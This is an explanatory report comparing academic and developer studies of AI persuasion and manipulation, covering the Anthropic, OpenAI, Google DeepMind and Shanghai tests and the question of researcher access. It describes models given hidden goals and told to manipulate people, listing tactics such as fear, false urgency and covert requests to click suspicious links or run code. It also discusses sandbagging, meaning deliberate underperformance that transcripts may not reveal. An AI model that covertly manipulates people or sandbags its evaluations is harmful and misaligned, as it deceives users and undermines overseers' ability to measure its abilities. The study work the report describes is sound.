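For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Five Claude models from three generations then argued for the same claims, using four prompts each. The four prompts were for a compelling case, an expert's rhetoric, logical reasoning, and an argument that could include invented facts and sources. At one argument per prompt, the models wrote 1,120 arguments, compared with 168 by people.

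The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated their support again. The persuasiveness score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers per argument and then over all arguments from the same source.

The newer models scored higher than the older ones, both among the small, cheap models and among the large ones. Human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the time, could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant difference between Claude 3 Opus and human writers in their single-message study.

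As a control, some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely changed, so careless clicking probably does not explain the results. But people are much surer about the freezing point of water than about an unfamiliar policy, so this control does not show how far policy opinions drift on their own between two ratings. Such drift would inflate every score, but it should not affect the comparison between Claude and the human writers.

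Each model's score is an average over the four prompts. This probably understates what a determined user could have achieved, because someone running a disinformation campaign would use the most persuasive prompt. The prompt that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive overall, and logical reasoning worked better than emotional rhetoric.

Anthropic also tried to replace the human readers with models, which would have made the test much cheaper, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. Durmus and colleagues suggest that models may favor their own arguments, agree too readily with what they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. The human scores may also be part of the problem, because people find different arguments convincing, which makes an average of three readers noisy. Even a good automated judge would not have matched those averages closely.

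The results do not apply to current models. Costello and colleagues have since measured a 23-point rise in belief when Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in conversation, a format the 2024 study did not test.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI made persuasion part of its procedure for deciding whether a model was safe to release. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories of dangerous capability, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate each category from "low" to "critical".

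OpenAI published the ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One of its tests used r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers later ran their covert experiment. OpenAI had models write replies to existing posts, without posting them, and human raters scored how persuasive these and the forum users' own replies were. OpenAI then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model would score higher than one from a person. Raters judged how persuasive a text seemed, so the test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

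Two other tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from another. In MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a secret word without realizing that this was the aim.

By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month, the company published a second version of the framework, which dropped the category. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

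- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

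OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it does not say which criteria they fail. Measurability seems unlikely to be the problem, since the company had been measuring persuasion for more than a year. Severity and speed are more likely obstacles. Mass fraud or a manipulated election could do damage on the required scale, but the harm would build up through many separate conversations and be hard to trace to one model.

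OpenAI also argues that many of these risks need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists three ways the company will deal with persuasion instead: the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. None of these requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is.

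In its framework, OpenAI promises further study of models' "persuasive and relational capabilities". But it has committed to publishing major releases' test results only in the tracked categories, which are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company could therefore find that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one without having to tell the public.

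OpenAI also did not make persuasion one of the framework's research categories, a new list of capabilities that it studies but does not yet track. Persuasion is included there only as part of "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's description of that ability includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access.

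Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk, which fits the company's own explanation. The change probably had little immediate effect on releases, since OpenAI had already released models rated "medium". OpenAI wrote that the new framework removed the "low" and "medium" levels for every category because they had played no operational role.

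### Google's first tests with people

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, briefly describes tests of whether they could persuade or deceive people in one-on-one conversations. The models sometimes succeeded, but the results were mixed. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, give much more detail. They compared Gemma 2, a model with open weights, with several Gemini models in four tests on Prolific:

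- In Charm Offensive, the participant and the model play old friends catching up. The participant then answers questions about the chatbot, such as whether they felt a personal connection.
- In Hidden Agenda, the participant expects help with learning something new. The model secretly tries to get them to click a suspicious link, look up a researcher's email address or run unreadable code in their browser.
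- In Money Talks, the model asks the participant to give part of a £20 bonus to charity.
- In Web of Lies, the model discusses simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. It argues for the correct answer in half of the conversations and the wrong answer in the rest.

| Result | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who felt a personal connection | 69% | 82% | 80% |
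| Participants who clicked the link | 18% | 36% | 34% |
| Participants who ran the code | 14% | 17% | 11% |
| Average shift toward the correct answer | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Average shift toward the wrong answer | 1% | 3% | −1% |

In the last test, human persuaders moved people 20% toward correct answers and 23% toward wrong ones. The models did as well as the human persuaders when arguing for correct answers, but much worse when arguing for wrong ones. The human figures have wide margins of error, at 13 and 14 points, but the gap for wrong answers is too large to be chance. In the later quiz experiment of 2025, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled people more often than paid human persuaders did.

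Money Talks produced no clear effect. Average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10 across the models and a group that donated without talking to a chatbot, and the differences could be due to chance. The result is also dated, since Claude Opus 4.6 later raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

About a third of participants in the Hidden Agenda test clicked a suspicious link, which makes it look like the most alarming of the tests. However, no control group received the same request without persuasion, so it is unclear how many would have clicked anyway. Riviere and colleagues think participants complied partly because they trusted a study on Prolific.

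### The difference between persuasion and manipulation

Google DeepMind now tests for what it calls harmful manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which deliberately creates a false belief, is a form of manipulation.

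*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) uses a medical example to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A model persuades when it offers facts to help someone make a good decision about their health, and manipulates when it frightens them into a bad one.

Persuasion and manipulation need different tests, because the size of a change in opinion does not show how the model caused it. To detect manipulation, someone has to examine what the model wrote.

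Akbulut and colleagues connect this with two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a model tries to undermine someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up with a belief or decision that is bad for them. The researchers measure process harm by how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and outcome harm by how many people change their beliefs or behavior (efficacy).

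Akbulut and colleagues' efficacy measure counts every change, including those caused by sound arguments. A participant who learns something useful about an investment and moves money accordingly raises the score as much as one who moves money because the model frightened them. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason.

Persuasion that uses true statements selectively is harder to classify. A model that promotes a conspiracy theory using only accurate statements, as in one experiment by Costello and colleagues, is arguably manipulating people.

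### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in total. They ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each of three countries, the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a public policy. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented dietary supplements, one that worked better and one that had fewer side effects.

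The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- The control group turned over cards with arguments or reviews that favored one option.
- A second group talked with Gemini for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal of promoting one option, and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- A third group talked with Gemini when it had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

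Afterward, participants could act on their choice by giving part of a bonus to a campaign group that shared their view of the policy, investing a small extra payment using their own strategy, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only in the debrief.

The table shows percentages calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios. The rows on switching cover only people who initially preferred the other option.

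| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the extra payment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. In the finance studies, 327 people switched funds after talking with the manipulative version and 175 did not. Among those who saw the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

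(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 3.44.

The share of people who switched rose from 35% to 65%, which is a little less than double, so the 3.44 figure does not mean that 3.44 times as many people switched.

The model clearly changed opinions on policy and finance more than the cards did. The cards were also one-sided, so these figures measure how much a conversation adds to reading a few arguments, and the model's total effect would be larger. The evidence on behavior is weaker, because the increase in investment is well beyond chance but the differences in donations and supplement trials are not.

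Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the effect in finance was strong because the conversation helped people understand the technical details better than the cards did, so the effect may not be a sign of manipulation. In the health studies, participants found the model repetitive and less helpful, possibly because its guardrails made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

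### When more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

The researchers then looked for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming an outside group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the sources around them. At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

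The instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the share of people who switched sides on the policy rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all three subjects, the manipulative version did significantly better than the other on only three of twelve outcomes. Two of those were in the health studies, where participants also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable and helpful, so its advantage there may not have come from the tactics.

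Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off. But the researchers did not assign the individual tactics at random, and a model may use guilt because someone is already resisting, which would produce the same pattern.

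A language model identified the tactics. It agreed with expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. The large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% probably reflects a real difference, but neither figure is precise.

The list also has no separate category for false factual claims, so it covers them only when they take a form such as a false promise or an exaggerated danger. This gap is significant because accuracy fell as persuasion rose in the British study of 77,000 participants. A model that avoided guilt and fear could score well on this test even if it gave people a long list of factual claims and a third of them were wrong.

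Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen a view they already held but more likely to take action. Most persuasion experiments have used American or British participants, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

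### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out which capabilities would require the company to take extra precautions. The first version dates from May 2024, according to Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to the third version in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this capability, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

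Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level to give itself time to respond. If a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans its response. If a model reaches the critical level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public, and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, arguing that manipulation causes harm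 relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports the first tests under this rule. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the comparison without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it did not reach the alert threshold. Google judged the model acceptable for release.

Comparing a model with earlier ones shows whether the risk is growing. It is less informative about how large the risk already is, because a model can be no more persuasive than its predecessor and still be very persuasive. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, Gemini 3 moved about 15% of people to the other side of a policy question in November 2025. This is consistent with Google's finding, because the threshold requires severe harm as well as persuasion.

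In April 2026, Google added a lower tier to its framework, for harm that is significant but not severe. The new tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and risks from AI research and misaligned models. It does not cover manipulation, so a model that helped fraudsters cheat many people of small sums might not reach any threshold.

These tests also do not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. King notes that Google tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism separately. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an outside study from the research organization FAR.AI, reports how often models try to persuade when asked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on clearly harmful subjects, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including some about mass murder. The study measured attempts, not their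 effect on people, but it shows that a model below Google's manipulation threshold may still argue for almost anything when asked.

### Games between two models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested how well models persuade people and other models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the laboratory's earlier experiment, in which models tried to shift people's opinions on nine controversial topics over several turns of conversation. More capable models were generally more persuasive, and weaker ones sometimes reinforced the opinion they were arguing against.

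For the 2026 report, the researchers tested ten newer models in two games without human participants. In one game, each model tried to change the opinion of another model that played a voter. In the other, it tried to influence how a model voted. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Persuading model | Average shift in opinion (study's own scale) | Conversations that shifted opinion as intended | Successful attempts to influence a vote |
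|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

Success rates this high are not reliable predictions of how often a chatbot would persuade people. Even in the debunking conversations by Costello and colleagues, almost half of the human participants did not lower their rating. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so the model playing the voter may be persuaded by arguments that a person would ignore.

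The Shanghai researchers accept this explanation, and call the tendency a "compliance-obedience bias". They also used 9,566 records of human behavior to train two small models to resist persuasion, and tested them against eight persuading models. With the same eight persuaders, the smaller model's average opinion shift fell from 3.33 to 1.34, or about 60%. (Their report gives 3.56 and 62%, but the eight results it lists average 3.33.) A score in such a game therefore depends heavily on the model being persuaded, and a developer could lower the scores of all its models by testing them on a model that is harder to persuade.

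The rankings also depend on the game. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the lowest success rate of the ten models at shifting opinions and the highest at influencing votes. GPT-5.2 did poorly in both games, but this may reflect unwillingness more than lack of skill, since it also refused or failed to argue for conspiracy theories in most of its conversations with people.

A model's success at persuading an artificial partner can understate its effect on people as well as overstate it. In the harder version of the policy game by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 rarely persuaded a computer program but often persuaded people.

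Games such as MakeMePay can still be useful for comparing a new model with an older one. If the game and the listener stay the same, a sharp rise in the score suggests that the persuading model has changed in some way, and the developer can then pay for a study with people. Games are also cheap and quick to run, which matters to companies that release new models every few months. However, MakeMePay is not suited to estimating how many people would hand over their savings.

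Simulated participants also allow tests that would be unethical with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues had a model play people with different levels of knowledge and resistance, so they could use more hostile prompts than they were willing to try on the public. When told to manipulate these simulated participants, the model being tested used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real people. Without explicit instructions, the rate was 22.3%, compared with 8.8% with real people. The researchers think the rates were higher because simulated participants behave differently in conversation, although the harsher prompts may also have contributed.

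## How the two kinds of testing compare in rigor

The best developer tests of persuasion use much the same methods as academic experiments. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 10,000 people in three countries and let them act on their views with small sums of money. The weakest developer tests have no human participants. In OpenAI's game, for example, one model tries to con another out of money. The table compares the usual practices of developers and academics.

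| | Academic experiments | Developers' own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Almost always | In Google's 2026 studies; games between models have nobody to assign |
| Control group | Usually a chat on an unrelated topic | Cards with arguments (Google); arguments against indisputable facts (Anthropic) |
| Preregistration | Most of the main studies | Not standard; some companies set risk thresholds in advance |
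| Sample size | A few hundred people to about 77,000 | 3,832 people (Anthropic), 10,101 (Google), none in games |
| Target of persuasion | People | People, other models or simulated people |
| Outcome | Change in a rating; sometimes a signature or donation | Change in a rating, small payments, raters' scores, game results, manipulative tactics |
| Follow-up | In some studies, after ten days to ten months | Usually none |
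| Open data | Often data and code, sometimes whole conversations | Arguments and scores (Anthropic); mostly summary figures in system cards |
| Peer review | For journal articles, often after a working paper | Rare before publication |
| Conflict of interest | Striking results help careers; some teams test their own methods | The company sells the model it is judging |
| Delay after a model's release | Usually months | Results can be ready before release |

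The difference in follow-up matters less than it seems to, because a company that has to decide next week whether to release a model can't wait two months for results, and it can use academic estimates of how quickly effects fade. Preregistration and open data matter more, because they limit how people with a stake in the result can analyze and report the data. Developers have the larger stake, since a high score could delay a product.

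Academics have conflicts of interest too. The team that devised the debunking conversations has also taken part in most of the studies that extend them. But other universities can rerun an academic experiment to check for a wrong result, whereas only the developer can repeat a test of an unreleased model.

### Errors that peer review missed

The conspiracy study passed peer review at *Science* in 2024 despite inconsistent screening and faulty rows in its data file. The journal's publisher awarded the study the Newcomb Cleveland Prize in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch, and by June it had been cited 192 times. The journal issued its warning that month, 21 months after publication. Peer reviewers also missed the calculation error in the study of debates between GPT-4 and survey participants. Salvi and colleagues corrected it more than a year after their paper came out.

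Phelan's notice indicates that public data helped expose the conspiracy study's faults. Readers could recalculate the study's figures because the researchers had released the file.

A large replication project suggests that peer review guarantees little in the social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. About 55% of the findings held up, or about 49% when each paper was weighted equally. Small replication samples don't explain the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

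AI persuasion research probably has a better record than that. Its main studies are large and mostly preregistered, and several separate teams have found that conversations with chatbots shift opinions. The details are less certain than the general effect. For example, the debate study's claim that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive did not hold after the correction.

Developers have published few corrections of this kind, but that is weak evidence that their figures are right. If a system card gives only a percentage, readers cannot recalculate it. Readers can spot the mistaken average in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's report only because the laboratory listed the results behind it.

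### What only a developer can test

A developer can measure how persuasive a model is early enough to delay its release. It can also test the model before adding guardrails, or train a special version to be as persuasive as possible. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to report both "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" risk, meaning the risk before and after safeguards are added. An outsider who buys access to the finished product can usually measure only the post-mitigation risk.

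Developers can have results months before academic researchers do, as happened with GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) is dated February 27, 2025, the day of the model's release, and describes safety tests the company had already completed. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their fieldwork, which included GPT-4.5, on May 12. Their paper first appeared in July, about five months after the release, and the peer-reviewed version came out in *Science* in December, about nine months after the release.

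News coverage can add to the delay. On December 1, 2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) described DebunkBot as new. The models listed with the article are GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all more than a year old by then. Costello and colleagues had already released an earlier version of the research, which covered only the experiment on the attempted assassination of Trump.

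Academics can collect data much faster than they publish it. Chen, Kalla and Le had participants talk with Gemini 3 in November 2025, the month Google released it. Most of the delay seems to come from analysis, writing and peer review. Releasing a working paper can shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

A developer's head start helps only if the company runs the test. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the revised framework, rates the models in three tracked categories, which do not include persuasion. Moore and colleagues later tested o3's persuasiveness from outside the company and published their results in 2026. The revision also weakened a second advantage. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

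Internal tests can also miss some of a model's ability. In OpenAI's test, hired raters placed GPT-4o's replies at about the 78th percentile of those by r/changemyview users. In the covert Zurich experiment on the same forum, AI accounts using GPT-4o reached about the 98th percentile by the number of users who said they had changed their minds. Linch takes the gap as a sign that ordinary tests underestimate what models can do.

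That is possible, but a rater's score and a public award measure different things, and the Zurich accounts also had invented life stories to help them. The comparison is a reason not to treat a rater's score as an upper limit, but it does not show how far below the true limit the score was.

### When a refusal looks like a lack of ability

Outside researchers see only the text a model sends back. If the model declines to argue for a position, or argues for the opposite one, participants do not move as instructed and the model gets a low score. The average effect combines two things:

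average effect = p × (effect when the model tries) + (1 − p) × (effect when it does not),

where p is the share of conversations in which it tries.

The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories allow a rough calculation. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it promoted the theory in 85.2% of conversations, and belief rose by 4.55 points on average. In the other 14.8%, belief fell by 14.4 points. The effect when it tried was therefore about

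(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 = 7.8 points.

A reader who took the average as a measure of ability would underestimate the model by about 40%.

GPT-5.2 is the clearest documented case of a model whose refusals hide how persuasive it could be. Judged only by the change in belief, it was by far the worst of the four models at promoting conspiracy theories, but in most conversations it refused or argued against the theory. It can persuade, since it debunked such theories effectively in a separate experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it could raise belief in a conspiracy theory if its training did not make it resist. The conversations in which it complied are a poor guide, because it may have complied mainly when the theory was mild.

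Researchers can avoid the mistake by separately measuring whether the model attempted the task. Costello and colleagues had another model read the first substantive reply in each conversation and judge whether it argued for the assigned side. This catches open refusals and most reversals, but it can miss a model that begins as instructed and drifts later. A model might also argue for the assigned side but do it badly on purpose, which a transcript would not necessarily reveal. OpenAI calls intentional underperformance "sandbagging" and lists it among the capabilities it studies.

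Refusals are part of the result when a test measures what an ordinary customer could do with the product, but they are a flaw when it measures what the model could do if it were stolen or if a determined user removed its guardrails. A developer can run both kinds of test on the same model.

Outside researchers can sometimes test models without guardrails too. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories without guardrails as with them. This is reassuring about outside tests of GPT-4o, but the standard version almost always complied anyway, so removing its guardrails could change little. The same comparison would be far more informative for GPT-5.2, which Costello and colleagues tested only in its standard version.

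### Models that change or disappear

To repeat an experiment exactly, a researcher needs the same model, which the company can alter or withdraw at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o from seven months apart and found that the newer one was more persuasive and less accurate. If one team had tested "GPT-4o" in the summer of 2024 and another had repeated the study the next spring, the second could have reported a failed replication even though neither had made a mistake.

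Researchers can guard against this by requesting a dated version of the model and reporting the date, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Results from live services are harder to attribute to one model version. Dollman names two models behind the public debunkbot site, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but gives one set of results for both. A change in visitors' responses over those months could come from the model, the visitors or the news.

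Outside researchers can't repeat an experiment on a dated version of a model once the company has switched it off. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July, the same month that Hackenburg and colleagues first published their results for it. Other researchers can reanalyze the data from those conversations, but only OpenAI could run new ones with the model.

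Experiments on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen can be repeated, since anyone who has downloaded a version can keep using it. But these models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, so researchers have to choose between a result that others can repeat and one about the most advanced systems. When a commercial model is no longer available, researchers can instead repeat the design with a different model. The debunking experiments have held up well when repeated this way with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a replication supports the general finding but can't confirm the exact size of the effect measured with the original model.

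### The UK AI Security Institute's studies

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and sells no models. It ran its two large persuasion studies with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics and Stanford, and MIT researchers also worked on the first. Both studies resemble the best academic work in design, with random assignment, control conversations and preregistered experiments. University ethics committees and a board at the institute reviewed both studies.

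Both of the government institute's studies used models that others could also get. In the first, Hackenburg and colleagues used only open-weight models and commercial ones already on sale. The second, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used only commercial models as its AI persuaders.

The institute mostly contributed money, engineers and computing power, on a scale few university departments could afford. The second study's professional canvassers earned £140 an hour. If each conversation ran the median length, their time in the chats alone comes to about 400 hours, or £55,000, before any prizes. The researchers also paid champion debaters to prepare, and the institute's engineers helped build software to match human persuaders with participants in real time.

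The main results therefore did not depend on privileged access to a company's models. A university with the same budget could have compared conversations with single messages, or the AI with champion debaters. The results on model size and on training small models to persuade required a national supercomputer and people who knew how to use it, both hard to get, but not a developer's permission.

The arrangement makes the research less open. Data and code for the second study are public, but under the institute's policy the researchers released only 24 example conversations. They say that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labeled with changes in opinion could help someone train a more persuasive model. The second worry is well founded, since Hackenburg and colleagues had built their reward model from such conversations. By contrast, Costello and colleagues let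 anyone browse the conversations from their experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o.

Outsiders can still check most of the second study's statistics, because the researchers published the measures they computed from the transcripts. But outsiders can't check the counts of factual claims against the original text, and the researchers' explanation of the AI's lead depends on those counts. The researchers were more open about dropout. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants left before giving a final answer, and in the first two experiments the rate differed between groups. The researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the comparison, and the AI stayed ahead even at the end of the range least favorable to it.

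The institute has less reason than a company to want a reassuring result, but a body that exists to study AI risks has some reason to find them important. Publishing the plan and the data makes this less of a concern.

### Whether safety research needs privileged access

A common argument for doing safety research inside an AI company is that useful work requires earlier and fuller access to the most advanced models than the public gets. The persuasion experiments offer a way to test this claim, because researchers with very different levels of access have studied the same question.

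The best case for privileged access is that developers can do and learn things that outsiders can't. Outsiders could measure the newer GPT-4o's gain in persuasiveness over the older version only after release, and they still can't say what in OpenAI's training caused it. Their best method, the reward model, made commercial models only slightly more persuasive. A developer that can change the weights and learn from millions of users might do far better, so outside experiments don't set an upper limit on how persuasive a company could make a model. Developers also know how people use their products. Only Anthropic could have produced the evidence on how often Claude users ask for voting advice, because it comes from the company's own records.

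Outside researchers have already learned a good deal about AI persuasion without the access developers have. They used rented or downloaded models to show that personal data add little to persuasion, that models become less accurate when prompted to pack in facts, and that an AI can beat champion debaters in a text chat. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service from commercial models to test hidden persuasion over eight weeks. The main limits on these studies were the supply of participants, skilled opponents and time. OpenAI had full access to its own models but stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk.

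On this evidence, researchers don't generally need privileged access to measure how a model's words affect people. They need the model's output and a well-designed experiment with human participants. Privileged access is necessary for narrower questions: whether to release a model that is not yet public, what a model that refuses could do without its guardrails, and how much more persuasive a developer could deliberately make it. These questions matter a good deal for catastrophic risks, so the argument for access is strongest there.

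Persuasion is also unusually well suited to outside research, because the effect shows up in people's answers. Researchers may need a model's weights and training history, however, to learn why it chose a particular argument or whether it is underperforming on purpose.

Outside researchers could also get privileged access without working for the developer. A developer could lend them an unreleased model without guardrails for a preregistered experiment, and agree beforehand that they may publish any result. The UK institute would be an obvious partner, but neither of its two large persuasion studies used such an arrangement.

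## How the two kinds of testing have influenced policy and practice

Developers' tests can affect decisions directly, because a company can make a model's release depend on the result. Academic experiments can affect decisions only if journalists, officials or companies notice them, and it is often hard to tell whether anyone acted on a particular study. For example, a company that tightens its rules a month after a striking paper appears may have done so for other reasons.

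### Citations, a prize and press coverage

The 2024 conspiracy study has attracted much attention, with 192 citations and the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science gives to the year's most outstanding paper. The association also publishes *Science*, where the study appeared, so the prize was not an outside endorsement. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026), Costello says the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they rechecked all the data. They evidently missed the faults that later led the journal to issue an expression of concern.

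The study also reached the general press. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists an article in the New York Times and an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review. The Wall Street Journal interviewed Rand in May 2026 for *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories*. Ward wrote in the introduction that most participants changed their minds and still held their new views two months later. But only 27.4% of the treatment group in the first study finished below the midpoint of the belief scale.

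University announcements can exaggerate too. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* gives the 51% gain from post-training without mentioning that it came from one small model and that commercial models gained far less. An official who read only the announcement would overestimate what further training can add to the best models.

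People at AI companies also read this research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues in issue 414 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the words "Superpersuasion is here". The experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader. Clark treated the result as one of several old worries about AI that had come true, and also reported that Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. He took the study seriously, but the newsletter doesn't describe any decision that followed from it.

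### Links to governments

The closest link between academic persuasion research and a government is in Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute helped run the two largest studies. Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author of the 77,000-person study, was a doctoral student at Oxford and a research scientist at the institute, so at least one part of the British government knew the results before they were public. Funding the research does not mean that the government changed any policy because of it.

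US lawmakers have concentrated on fake content. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 recommending measures against deceptive election material. OpenAI supports two Senate bills on AI and elections. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the other would require a report with voluntary guidelines for election offices. Neither bill deals with chatbots that openly argue for a candidate, which Lin and colleagues tested.

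### Debunking chatbots in public use

The chatbot from the conspiracy study is still free to use at debunkbot.com and now runs on Google's Gemini. Teachers have told Costello that they use it in lessons on critical thinking. The researchers have also built versions for the social network Bluesky, where users can tag the bot and it replies publicly on whether a post is accurate. In May 2026, Rand told Ward that versions for X and Facebook were coming soon.

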